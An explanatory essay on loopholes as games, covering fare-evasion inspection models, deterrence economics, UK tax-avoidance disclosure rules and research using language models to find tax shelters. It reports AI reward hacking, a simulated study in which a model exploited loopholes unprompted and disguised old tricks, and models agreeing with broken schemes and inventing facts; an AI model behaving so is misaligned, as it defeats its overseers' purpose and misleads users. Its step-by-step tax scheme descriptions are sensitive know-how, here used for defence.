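# Rule systems as games: why people and AI systems exploit loopholes, and what defenders can learn

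## Rules, loopholes and payoffs

A rule system consists of rules and a way of judging who has met them, and it determines who gets a reward or a penalty. Examples include a tax code, a tram company's ticket rules, an exhaust test for cars and a benchmark for AI models. Rule makers have a purpose, such as raising revenue or cleaning the air, but they can reward or punish only what the rules describe and somebody checks. A loophole is an action that defeats the purpose of the rules but that the rules allow or fail to catch. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps to work out when somebody will use a loophole and what rule makers can do about it.

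Much of the current vocabulary comes from computer security. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who teaches at Harvard's Kennedy School, applied it to law, finance and sport in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), an essay for Harvard's Belfer Center, and the book *A Hacker's Mind* (2023). The essay defines a hack as "something that a system allows, but that is unintended and unanticipated by its designers". Under a companion definition, the hack also comes at the expense of some other part of the system. Schneier insists that such hacking is not cheating, because the hacker follows the rules while subverting their intent.

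Tax law has fairly exact counterparts to software bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits. A bug is a flaw, a vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a worked-out way of using it. A drafting mistake in the US tax act of 2017 left some bereaved military families with unexpected tax bills of $10,000 or more. Schneier counts this as a bug but not a vulnerability, because nobody could use it to lower their taxes. The "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" was a vulnerability. Technology companies assigned their intellectual property to Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to move profits to places with little or no tax. The vulnerability came from the way several countries' laws interacted, so no single legislature had written it.

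All this assumes that we can tell what the designers wanted. When Schneier announced the book in *New Book*, a post on his blog Schneier on Security, a reader objected that a loophole that survives an audit or a trial is part of the rules, and that the accountant who found it understands the rules better than the people who wrote them. Schneier agreed, and said the same of hackers and programmers. The concession does little to weaken his argument, because a court can find a scheme lawful without settling whether it defeats the purpose of the law.

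### Three ways to beat a rule

Schneier's definition leaves out people who break a rule and hope nobody notices. They also gain by defeating the rule's purpose, as do people who improperly influence the referee. It helps to distinguish exploiting loopholes, breaking rules and influencing the referee, because they need different fixes.

People can openly follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. When the 2017 tax act capped the deduction for property taxes from 2018 onwards, some Americans paid their 2018 bills in 2017. Just before the end of the year, the tax authority settled the dispute over what the rule covered by ruling that most of these payments did not qualify. Defenders, the people who write, enforce or repair the rules, do not always want to close a loophole. In *The Big Idea*, an essay on the book, Schneier points out that hockey accepted the curved stick and airlines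 continued to allow "mileage runs" (flights taken only for the points) but made them less rewarding, while Formula One banned six-wheeled cars in 1983.

Some rule-breakers, such as fare dodgers, rely on not being seen. Everybody knows what the rule means, so wording it better won't help, and the defender has to look for violations.

The remaining way is to influence whoever judges compliance. A passenger can bribe the inspector, and a manufacturer can choose and pay the laboratory that certifies its product. More inspections do not help if the inspector has been influenced. Lobbyists instead influence the people who write the rules. Schneier describes the special provisions they get into tax bills as hacks of the legislative process, comparable to a programmer planting a backdoor in software.

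### A ticket and a fine

Take a tram line without barriers, where a ticket costs 3 and the fine for travelling without one is 60. The players are a passenger, who buys or dodges, and the operator, who checks or does not. A payoff is what an outcome is worth to a player, after costs and penalties. Compared with buying a ticket, dodging is worth 3 if no inspector comes and 3 − 60 = −57 if one does. With a chance p of inspection, the dodger's average payoff is

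3 − 60p

and dodging pays whenever p is below 3/60, or 5%.

A player's best response is the action that gives the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the operator never checks tickets, the passenger's best response is to dodge the fare. If passengers dodge, the operator's best response is to check. But once the operator checks everybody, all the passengers buy tickets, so checking wastes staff time and the operator does better to stop. An equilibrium is a set of actions in which each player's action is a best response to the others'. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that no pair of fixed choices in such a game is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, both sides play a mixed strategy, which means they choose among actions at random with set probabilities.

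Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs, because a player will mix two options only if both are worth the same to it. For passengers, buying and dodging are worth the same when the operator's checking rate is 5%. For the operator, suppose that a check costs it 2, and that the city keeps the fines but pays it 20 for each dodger it catches. Checking then breaks even when 2 in 20 passengers, or 10%, are dodging. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives the general result that the inspection rate equals the offender's gain divided by the penalty, and the offence rate equals the inspector's cost divided by the inspector's reward. Doubling the fine to 120 would therefore halve the checking rate to 2.5% and still leave 10% of passengers dodging.

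That conclusion is odd, and it depends on perfectly rational players and an operator that cuts checks as soon as doing so is profitable. It changes under commitment, where one side fixes its policy first, knowing that the other will see it and respond. If the operator commits to checking slightly more than 5% of passengers, buying a ticket becomes the better choice for all of them. In the mixed equilibrium, 1,000 trips bring 50 checks that cost 100, five captures that earn back the 100, and 100 unpaid fares, for a loss of 300. Under commitment, the checks still cost about 100 and catch nobody, but every passenger pays, so the operator is better off by about 200.

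*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), which studies an inspector with a limited number of inspections, calls this first-mover advantage "inspector leadership" and finds that the other side acts legally for as long as inspections remain. In *Fare Evasion in Transit Networks* (2014), the transport operator also moves first. It sets the chance of inspection on each stretch of line within a budget, and passengers then choose a route and decide whether to pay. Keeping to the promised inspections is hard in practice, because checks that catch nobody look like a waste of money. Passengers also have to believe that the checks will happen. *Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of ticket inspection, notes that uniformed inspectors deter fare dodging by making passengers think they are more likely to be caught, whereas plain-clothes inspectors are more likely to catch those who dodge.

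### When an attack pays

The economist Gary Becker put the dodger's sum in general form in 1968, in *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted 1974). Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in some other activity. On this view offenders have the same basic motives as everybody else and face different benefits and costs. The expected utility of an offence is

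EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

where Y is the income from it, psychic satisfaction included, f is the money equivalent of the punishment, p is the chance of conviction, and U turns money into the value that the person puts on it. For someone indifferent to risk this comes down to Y − pf. Write g for the gain, F for the penalty and c for the cost of the attempt, including whatever else the attacker could have done with the time. An attack then pays when

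g > pF + c

The right-hand side is the attack's break-even value, the gain that just covers its cost. A defender can change any of the four quantities, and the tram line example shows how much each change reduces the inspectors' workload.

| Change to the tram line | Chance of inspection that stops dodging |
|---|---|
| None (ticket 3, fine 60) | 5% |
| Ticket price falls to 1.50 | 2.5% |
| Fine rises to 120 | 2.5% |
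| Dodging takes trouble worth 1 | 3.3% |
| Dodging takes trouble worth 3 | 0% |

The last row is the case for barriers: once an attempt costs as much as it gains, nobody has to catch anyone.

Raising the penalty seems the cheapest of these measures because it doesn't require paying more inspectors, but its deterrent effect has limits. Becker argued that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society loses least when the chance of conviction falls towards zero and penalties rise to match. He saw something similar in the English-speaking countries of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which caught few criminals but punished them severely. However, judges and juries may refuse to convict when the sentence is out of proportion, and a fine larger than everything an offender owns deters no more than one equal to it. People who like risk also respond more to a rise in the chance of conviction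 than to an equal percentage rise in the punishment. Judges have commonly found that certainty deters better than severity, and Becker took this as a sign that many offenders like risk.

Defenders have payoffs too. Becker measures the total loss from crime as the damage from offences plus the cost of catching and punishing offenders. This loss is generally smallest when some offences go uncaught, because past a certain point hiring another police officer costs more than the crimes it prevents would.

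The condition fits rule-breaking best. When someone keeps to the letter of a rule, p is the chance that a court or an authority rejects their reading, and F may be little more than the tax that was due all along, so threats do little to deter them.

### Measures that become targets

A valid ticket is close to what the tram operator cares about, a paid fare. Most purposes are harder to check, so defenders use a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a test score or a numerical limit. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. Goodhart's law now usually refers to the broader claim that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

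The reason is that people choose their best response to the rewards on offer. A proxy tracks the purpose as long as people raise it mainly by doing what the purpose requires. Once the score earns the reward, they look for the easiest way to raise it, which may not serve the purpose at all. When league tables in England ranked schools by passes at grade C, schools concentrated on pupils at the border between C and D, whose extra marks could affect the ranking, and had less reason to help the rest. Ticket inspection has the same problem. *Visible or Covert?* defines the efficiency of inspection as the number of evaders detected per unit of time, which is a reasonable measure for research. But an operator that paid its staff by that measure would pay nothing to a uniformed inspector whose presence had persuaded everyone on the tram to buy a ticket.

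In AI the proxy is often a number that steers the training. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, strengthening behaviour that earns a reward from a grader, which is the person, program or model that decides whether the system has completed its task. Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. In one early experiment that Schneier recounts, the task was to stack one block on another, and the program measured success by the height of the block's bottom face. The system learned to turn the block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. No one had to intend to beat the rule, because training strengthened any behaviour that scored.

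### Schneier's forecast

In 2021 Schneier predicted that AI systems would find loopholes in tax codes, financial regulation and political procedure faster than institutions could close them, perhaps hundreds or thousands at a time. People would tell some systems to look for loopholes, while other systems would find them by accident while pursuing an ordinary goal. He thought the accidental discoveries were more dangerous because nobody might notice them. At the time he called all this science fiction, but considered it plausible. In November 2026 he wrote in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* that it had begun to happen.

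In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model would exploit loopholes unprompted. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them from real regulations whose loopholes the authorities had since closed. For these 32, they removed the fixes and trained the model to score well under the old rules, without instructing it to look for loopholes. It rediscovered the loopholes behind 61% of the fixes. The model had most of this ability before the training, when it reached 54% with the same number of attempts. Memory may have helped, since the historical loopholes were public knowledge, but it cannot fully explain the results, because the method also found 52% of the loopholes planted in rule systems for invented worlds. A second language model simulated society throughout, and Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence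 of a mechanism, not as an estimate of real damage.

The researchers tried multiplying the penalties by as much as 20, which delayed the first successful exploit but hardly changed how many loopholes the model eventually found. A likely explanation is that a strategy within the wording of the rules seldom triggers a penalty, so p in the deterrence condition is close to zero and raising F barely increases the expected penalty. They also tried closing each loophole as it appeared, but new ones kept accumulating in five rule systems that they ran for 100 rounds. Some later strategies adopted the language of the repairs while still using the old trick.

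Unlike the simulation, real institutions can block exploits by interpreting the rules. Schneier's *AIs Hacking the Law* (2026) reports on researchers who used language models to find previously unrecorded loopholes in German law. They observe that courts block most exploits this way, but doubt that this will be enough once legal reasoning is cheap. AI lowers c in the condition, so schemes too small to cover a tax adviser's fee become profitable.

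The search for loopholes is furthest along in software, where the evidence is mixed. Mozilla used an Anthropic model to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser and fixed them, as Schneier reports in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026). Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* cites a Google finding that hackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the flaws found in the first half of 2026, so attacks lag far behind discovery. Repairs also lag, since companies fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, according to a study the editorial cites.

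Schneier expects defenders to win in the long run, because a legislature could run the same search for loopholes on a bill before passing it. Laws already in force are harder to defend, and their loopholes can stay open even after they are found. Successive US administrations have tried to close the carried-interest loophole, which lets fund managers pay a lower tax rate on their share of the profits, but lobbyists have kept it open for decades.

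## Tax law: loopholes, disclosure rules and AI search

Most tax schemes have no lobby like the fund managers' to protect them, and tax authorities try to shut them down. The attackers are taxpayers and the promoters who design and sell schemes for a fee. The defenders are the legislature, the tax authority and the courts. *Tax avoidance* (2012), by the National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending, explains the terms that the UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), uses. Tax planning uses a tax relief as Parliament intended, avoidance uses the law to gain an advantage that Parliament never intended, and evasion is illegal and involves fraud or concealment. Exploiting loopholes is therefore avoidance, and HMRC put its cost at £5 billion in 2010–11, against £4 billion for evasion.

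### Buying a stranger's loss

The distressed asset trust, a US scheme, combined two trust rules that look harmless separately. *Shelter Check* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2022) describes its structure, and the same researchers later gave an example with amounts. The scheme depends on an asset's basis, which is the figure (usually the purchase price) from which tax law measures a gain or loss.

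1. A foreigner who owes no US tax owns an asset with a basis of $100 that is now worth $20. The loss of $80 is real, but the foreigner has no US tax bill to set it against.
2. The foreigner puts the asset into a trust. Under section 1015(b) of the US tax code, the trust takes over the basis of $100.
3. An American with income to shelter pays the foreigner $20 to become the trust's beneficiary.
4. The asset moves to a second trust, whose terms allow the American to take the property at will. Section 678 treats anyone with that power as the owner for tax purposes. The basis is still $100.
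5. The second trust sells the asset to an unrelated buyer for $20. The sale produces a loss of $80, which goes on the American's tax return.

The American paid $20 and got $20 back, breaking even before fees and tax. At a tax rate of 40%, the deduction saves $32. Losses are deductible because they leave the taxpayer poorer, but someone else bore this loss. In 2008 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, added the scheme to its list of abusive transactions, which taxpayers must report or face penalties. Blair-Stanek and colleagues point out that Congress could have blocked it from the start by setting the basis at $20 in these circumstances.

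### Why a losing scheme can pay

A tax scheme can be worth buying even if a court would reject it. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) explains two standards that US tax advisers use. A legal analysis is correct if it would hold up in court. It has a "reasonable basis" if one or more legal authorities arguably support it, which may be enough to escape penalties if the taxpayer discloses the scheme. Many schemes meet only the weaker standard, and the taxpayers who use them hope they won't be audited. The IRS audits fewer than 1% of individual returns in a typical year, although it audits the very rich more often.

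The deterrence condition shows how much room this leaves. Suppose that the adviser charges $4 for the trust scheme, and let p be the chance that the IRS audits the American, challenges the deduction and wins. If the only consequence is paying the $32 that was due all along, the scheme pays when

32 > 32p + 4

which holds for any p below 87.5%. Adding the usual US penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax raises the cost of losing to $38.40 and lowers the break-even chance to 73%. A taxpayer who is certain to lose in court still gains on average unless the chance of an audit is higher than that.

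Disclosing a scheme removes the penalty but also alerts the tax authority to it. If the penalty is 20% of the tax, hiding the scheme is cheaper on average whenever it cuts the chance of losing by more than a sixth. If the chance of losing were 50% with disclosure and 5% without, the penalty would have to exceed nine times the tax before a taxpayer who considered only the expected cost would disclose.

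In Britain, HMRC won 51 of the 60 avoidance cases that judges decided between April 2010 and the National Audit Office's report in November 2012. But it had 41,000 cases open against individuals and smaller companies. Most had been open for one to five years, and the oldest dated from the early 1990s. Users kept the disputed money in the meantime and owed interest if they lost, so a failed scheme worked rather like a loan from the government. The promoter's fee often included a contribution to the legal costs of defending the scheme. The National Audit Office also found that HMRC's investigations did not put off new customers. The number of tax returns disclosing partnership loss schemes, in which partners set an inflated loss against their other income, rose from 337 to 2,169 over seven years in which HMRC was challenging such schemes.

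### Precise rules and broad standards

The obvious repair is to change the rule that the scheme used. This is quick and transparent, but promoters can also see what has changed and adapt. HMRC had identified 82 variants of the partnership loss scheme by 2012. After a March 2007 law restricted such schemes, promoters developed others that engineered interest deductions instead, and these soon put an estimated £1.1 billion of tax at risk with only 900 users. Each rule change also makes the tax code longer, which gives promoters more rules to exploit.

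Even a ruling that hurts taxpayers can create a loophole. In 1974 the IRS ruled that a company that exchanged its own shares for another company's had a basis of zero in the shares it received. A low basis normally means a larger taxable gain later. But when the foreign subsidiary of a US company bought property in the United States, the tax depended on the property's basis, so a basis of zero meant no tax. The accounting firm PwC saw that a foreign subsidiary could put cash and its own shares into a new US company, take back shares with a supposed basis of zero, and bring the cash home untaxed. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006, after the strategy came to light. Blair-Stanek and colleagues use the case to argue that lawmakers should check every new rule for loopholes, including those that look unfavourable to taxpayers.

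A broad standard can apply to a scheme even if the legislature did not foresee it. Under the US economic substance doctrine, which judges developed and Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. The distressed asset trust looks weak on both counts. The UK's general anti-abuse rule of 2013 applies to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action.

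Under a precise rule, a promoter can design a scheme that stops just short of the line and has almost no chance of losing. A broad standard, unlike a heavier fine, raises the chance of losing for every scheme near the line, including those that nobody has invented yet. But honest businesses cannot calculate that chance either, so some will pay for more advice or abandon transactions that the legislature would have welcomed. Many tax reliefs exist to encourage transactions that would be unprofitable without them, so the lack of a pre-tax profit cannot be enough to condemn a transaction.

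The barrister Graham Aaronson reviewed the question for the UK government and concluded that a narrow anti-avoidance rule aimed at abusive schemes would benefit the tax system, but a broad one would not. Parliament followed his advice, and the rule's narrowness limits both the uncertainty it creates and its reach. Officials described the rule as a backstop, and the experts the auditors consulted disagreed about how much it would achieve.

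Courts had already moved some way towards reading tax law by its purpose, but they look for that purpose mainly in the statute itself. In the British case of Mayes in 2011, a judge reluctantly found for the taxpayer, remarking that Parliament could not have intended the benefit. A US appeals court went further in the Summa Holdings case. The owners of an exporting business had combined a tax-free retirement account with a tax break for exports, and the court allowed the savings because Congress had deliberately enacted both provisions. When a result follows from two rules that the legislature plainly wanted, a judge may find no purpose that rules it out, and only new legislation can then prevent it.

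### Compulsory disclosure

The government needs to know about a tax avoidance scheme to legislate against it, and before 2004 HMRC learned about most schemes from tax returns that arrived months after the end of the tax year. The Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) regime was meant to shorten this delay. A promoter must describe a scheme to HMRC within five days of first marketing it. HMRC then issues a reference number, which the promoter passes to every client to put on their tax return. The rules identify schemes by "hallmarks", such as whether a promoter could charge a premium fee for it. Disclosure does not imply that a scheme is unlawful or that it works.

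The regime was also meant to make schemes less profitable to sell. A promoter recovers the cost of designing a scheme by selling it many times, and if the law changes within weeks, there may be too few sales to cover that cost. The National Audit Office describes one case in which, on 5 March 2012, a promoter disclosed a scheme for creating artificial property losses. Ministers announced a change in the law on 13 March, effective that day. HMRC estimated in 2009 that disclosure was bringing in an extra £225 million to £650 million a year.

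The number of new schemes then fell steeply. The first column below comes from HMRC's *Section 7* (2020), a paper on schemes that disguise pay as something else. The second column counts the disclosed schemes that new legislation addressed, in years running from June to May. It comes from a minister's 2011 answer to Parliament, which Tax Journal reported.

| Year | New schemes disclosed | Disclosed schemes met by new legislation |
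|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | 503 | – |
| 2005–06 | 607 | 223 |
| 2006–07 | 346 | 173 |
| 2007–08 | 277 | 101 |
| 2008–09 | 130 | 40 |
| 2009–10 | 177 | 18 |
| 2010–11 | 118 | 17 |
| 2011–12 | 129 | – |
| 2012–13 | 77 | – |
| 2013–14 | 38 | – |
| 2014–15 | 9 | – |
| 2018–19 | 16 | – |

Pinsent Masons' *Tax avoidance scheme disclosures at record low* (2013) gives a higher starting figure, 587 schemes in 2004/05, and the same 77 for 2012/13. It counts 2012/13 to the end of September, which may account for some of the difference. One of the firm's tax lawyers concluded that HMRC was "winning the battle, if not the war". An HMRC fact sheet also listed a fall in registered schemes, from 116 to 28 over four years, as one of the government's successes against avoidance.

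The number of schemes that new laws addressed fell faster than the number that promoters disclosed. It was more than a third of the number disclosed in 2005–06, but only about a seventh in 2010–11. Two changes in HMRC's position may explain the drop. By 2010–11 it had begun to draft broader provisions that covered whole families of schemes, and it believed that most of the schemes still on sale would fail in court under existing law.

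### Whether fewer disclosures meant fewer schemes

Part of the decline was real. Tax advisers told the National Audit Office that changes in the law had reduced opportunities and that the large accounting firms had mostly left the market to small specialists. The disclosure rules also widened over the years, as HMRC's *Tax avoidance disclosure statistics* (2006) already noted, so the later figures are low even though promoters had more to disclose.

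But the number of new schemes is a poor guide to how many people use them, because a single scheme can have more than a thousand users and last for years. While disclosures were falling, taxpayers entered scheme reference numbers on their returns more often, reaching about 10,000 times in each of the two years to 2011–12. The auditors found no evidence that use was declining. They also doubted that HMRC knew how much avoidance was going undisclosed. HMRC estimated that DOTAS captured 46% of the tax at risk from avoidance. Much of the rest lay outside the rules, but nobody had worked out how much of it promoters should have disclosed. In 2007, up to 40% of scheme users had left the reference number off their returns.

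Promoters had little reason to fear the penalty. HMRC opened 365 enquiries into suspected failures to disclose between September 2007 and 2012, and obtained 11 penalties of £5,000 each, an average of about £150 per enquiry. In most of the enquiries, HMRC concluded that the promoter had broken no rule. When it thought otherwise, the promoter could usually produce a lawyer's opinion that the scheme did not need disclosing, which counted as a "reasonable excuse". The opinion protected the seller much as a reasonable basis protects the American buyer.

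In 2014 the UK targeted the cash-flow advantage by giving HMRC the power to demand disputed tax before a court had ruled. HMRC could do this if any one of three conditions was met, one of which was that the scheme was notifiable under DOTAS. Registering a scheme now meant that its customers might have to pay at once. The year's disclosures dropped from 38 to 9. Disclosures of disguised pay schemes, in which workers receive most of their wages as loans that nobody expects them to repay, fell to zero, while the number of people using schemes stayed about the same. HMRC believes that the new power caused the drop. It estimates that promoters registered only about 113 of some 250 disguised pay schemes covered by a later tax charge on such loans.

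This is a variant of Goodhart's law, because the government made its measure less reliable by attaching a punishment to disclosure. A low number of disclosures, already weak evidence of success before 2014, was hardly evidence at all afterwards.

Estimates of the number of users give a better picture, but they also depend on how well HMRC detects schemes. Tax Journal's *Avoidance schemes on the rise* reports an increase from 22,000 to 30,000 people in the five years to 2018–19. HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2019 to 2020)* attributes a jump in 2017–18 mainly to better detection, because HMRC had started searching payroll data for schemes that promoters were hiding. The total was about 31,000 in 2020–21, according to *HMRC releases tax avoidance scheme summary* from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, and about 36,000 in 2022–23, according to HMRC's *Closing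 in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025). Better detection can explain some of the growth since 2013–14, but the estimates show no fall comparable to the collapse in disclosures.

The tax lost to avoidance schemes did fall. HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2018 to 2019)* says that schemes aimed at individuals cost about £1.3 billion in 2013–14 and less than half that by 2018–19. It attributes the fall to the anti-abuse rule and the demands for early payment. By the 2025 consultation the estimate was about £0.5 billion. That is about £14,000 per known user, compared with almost £60,000 in 2013–14, although the earlier count missed more people. Contractors and agency workers on middle incomes had replaced wealthy investors as the schemes' customers. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) gives a still lower figure of £0.2 billion for 2023–24, but part of that drop comes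 from a change in HMRC's method.

So the repairs reduced the cost of avoidance to the state but did not drive out the people who sell it. For several years, HMRC has counted 20 to 30 active promoters. TaxWatch, a UK think tank, suggests in *Is HMRC fighting the right fight on avoidance schemes?* (2024) that new promoters replace those that close. Higher penalties have not solved the problem either. A tribunal fined the promoter Hyrax Resourcing £1 million for failing to disclose a scheme that had brought in an estimated £38 million in fees. The company had no current assets, and the fees had probably gone to another entity, so TaxWatch expects HMRC to collect little.

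HMRC now depends less on promoters coming forward. By the end of 2024 it had registered 48 schemes itself, using powers from 2021. From 18 March 2026 it can also determine disclosure penalties instead of applying to a tribunal, according to Orbitax's *UK HMRC United Kingdom Updates Guidance on Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes*. LexisNexis' *Disclosure of tax avoidance schemes* notes that the Finance Bill that introduced this change also contained a ban on promoting schemes with no realistic prospect of success. The ban would allow action against promoters without waiting for thousands of customers' cases to finish.

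### Income that somebody else reports

DOTAS relies on the person who profits from a scheme to report it. Tax authorities have better sources for ordinary income, because employers report wages and banks report interest, and neither has much to gain from hiding the income.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues measured the difference this makes in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), an experiment with the Danish tax authority on a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

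The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayers reported. Since third parties report most Danish income, evasion was modest overall. Audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income the following year. Neither affected income that third parties reported, because there was little evasion to correct.

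The chance of detection can explain this gap, but penalties cannot, because the same law covers both kinds of income. A taxpayer who leaves out a salary contradicts a figure the authority already holds, so p is close to one even if the authority audits hardly anybody. Denmark's low overall evasion is therefore poor evidence that Danes are unusually honest, as many of them had no opportunity to cheat. Honesty may still matter, since some people declared income they could have hidden, but the experiment cannot easily separate honesty from caution.

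Kleven and colleagues randomised the audits and the letters but not how people earned their money, so those who choose self-employment may differ from employees in other ways. Auditors also miss some hidden income, so the true gap is probably wider than measured.

Third-party reporting helps less against avoidance. In the trust scheme, a broker could confirm that the asset had cost $100 and sold for $20, but that wouldn't make the deduction look more suspicious, because the facts were never in dispute. To detect the scheme, somebody has to notice what the rules allow in combination.

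### Searching the tax code with AI

In 2022 Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme proposed Shelter Check, software that would read the text of tax law and look for combinations of provisions that reduce tax. Most earlier work had searched tax returns for suspicious patterns, which reveals a scheme only after people have used it. Legislatures could use such software on bills, as Schneier also suggests, and courts and the IRS could use it on draft judgments and rulings.

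Blair-Stanek and colleagues give a simple reason why it is easier to check a draft than to clean up the existing law. Suppose that there are 100,000 legal authorities and that a scheme needs two of them. A new provision can combine with each of the existing ones, which makes 100,000 pairs to examine. Searching the existing law for loopholes means examining

100,000 × 99,999 / 2 = 4,999,950,000

pairs. Large accounting firms can afford that search more easily than the IRS or a university can, and a firm that found something would keep quiet.

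*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* tested language models on 36 known US schemes, 29 of them from the IRS list of abusive transactions. A tax expert needed at least nine hours to reconstruct each one, because the public descriptions leave out details that a taxpayer would need. Of the 36 schemes, 21 use the wording of the rules to avoid tax permanently, ten postpone tax, and five shift income or losses between taxpayers, as the distressed asset trust does. The expert also wrote a sabotaged version of each scheme, with one step changed so that it could not work. In the trust scheme, for example, the foreigner received the power over the second trust instead of the American.

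The models had to say whether each scheme was viable, meaning that it had a reasonable basis, without seeing the expert's analysis.

| Model | Real schemes judged viable | Broken schemes judged viable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Anthropic Claude 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |

An expert would have rejected all the broken schemes. The models tended to agree with whatever they read, and in early trials they invented facts that would make a scheme work. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked the stricter question of whether the broken schemes were correct, the first three models in the table rejected them all. But the researchers had rewritten the broken steps until those models did so, so the result does not measure how well they would do on schemes they had not seen.

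False alarms matter because a human has to check them, and many tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour. Suppose one in ten of the schemes that a search produces is viable. If o3's rates held, it would approve nearly all of the viable schemes and a third of the others, so about three-quarters of the schemes it approved would be worthless. Tax advisers who search for schemes also have to pay for this checking, but they can stop at the first scheme a client will buy, while a tax authority wants to find every viable scheme.

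The models did worse when they had to invent something. When a scheme was missing one step, the best model supplied a step equivalent to the original slightly more than half the time. Two older models, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, had to devise whole schemes from only the relevant law, a starting situation and a goal. The expert gave full marks to 11 of o1-preview's 36 schemes and 7 of Claude's. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current systems can do at least this well.

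One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, which pools several people's money and passes its gains and losses on to them, and a straddle, a pair of opposite bets in which one gains exactly what the other loses. In an example with invented amounts, a taxpayer owns 80% of the fund and each side of the straddle moves by $100. The fund first sells the losing side, and $80 of the loss goes to the taxpayer. The other members then put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10%. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning side, and only $10 of the gain goes to the taxpayer. The straddle has broken even, but the taxpayer can claim a net loss of $70. Congress had restricted the use of straddles to claim a loss while postponing the matching gain, but the scheme avoids this restriction because the fund sells both sides in the same year.

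The researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no trace of the idea. *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) nevertheless calls it "probably a loser in court" and says its users would probably have to report it. The expert gave it full marks for working under the authorities supplied, but a court could also ask whether the transactions had any economic substance. As the sums for the trust scheme showed, a scheme that would probably lose in court can still have value to someone who expects no audit. The researchers published only five of their 36 schemes and shared the full set with IRS researchers.

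A program can also search for loopholes without relying on a language model's judgment. In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) translated a selection of corporate and tax laws into formal rules and used a program to test thousands of ways to set up a multinational company. Every complete structure earned the same revenue in the same four countries, so profits after tax should have been nearly the same too. Sharp jumps in profit pointed to loopholes, and the most profitable group relied on the Dutch provisions behind the "Dutch Sandwich". The program needs no examples of abuse, but people must first translate the law by hand, and it can find loopholes only in the provisions they have translated.

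Both methods assume that the defender doesn't adapt. In *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, Bhattacharya (2025) at MIT made two language models compete. A planner proposed transactions that would reduce both the tax bill and the suspicion they aroused, and an auditor wrote patterns for detecting them. The test case was a known scheme that artificially raises an asset's basis, so that selling it produces less taxable gain. The planner repeatedly found the scheme, then discovered variants that worked better than the known ones. As each model adapted to the other, the advantage shifted back and forth between avoidance and enforcement. The inspection game shifts in a similar way when neither side commits to a policy, although here the models were also inventing new moves.

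Until defenders have a working Shelter Check, its inventors want the IRS to make taxpayers report any strategy that they or their advisers found with AI tools unavailable to the public. US law already requires taxpayers to report some schemes because of how they were sold, for instance if the adviser demanded secrecy or promised to refund part of the fee if the tax benefits were denied. The proposal shares a weakness with DOTAS because it relies on advisers to volunteer how they found a strategy, which a tax return does not show. It would also have missed the straddle scheme, which came from a publicly available model.

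## Payment fraud: who bears the loss

When a tax scheme works, the government that writes the rules also loses the money. In payment fraud, banks and other payment firms defend against thieves and fraudsters, but the loss often falls on someone else. For example, a bank decides how well to protect an account, yet the law may leave the customer to pay if a thief empties it. How hard these firms try to prevent fraud depends on how much of the loss they bear.

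### Disputed cash withdrawals

Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), an early paper on the economics of computer security, compares countries with different rules for disputed cash-machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

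Anderson writes in *The Threat* that "when Alice guards a system and Bob pays the cost of failure, things break". Suppose a security measure costs 6 and prevents 10 in fraud losses. A bank that bears all its fraud losses will buy the measure. A bank that can pass 80% of them on to customers would save only 2, so it will not. The customers would save 8, but they cannot install the measure because they don't run the cash machines.

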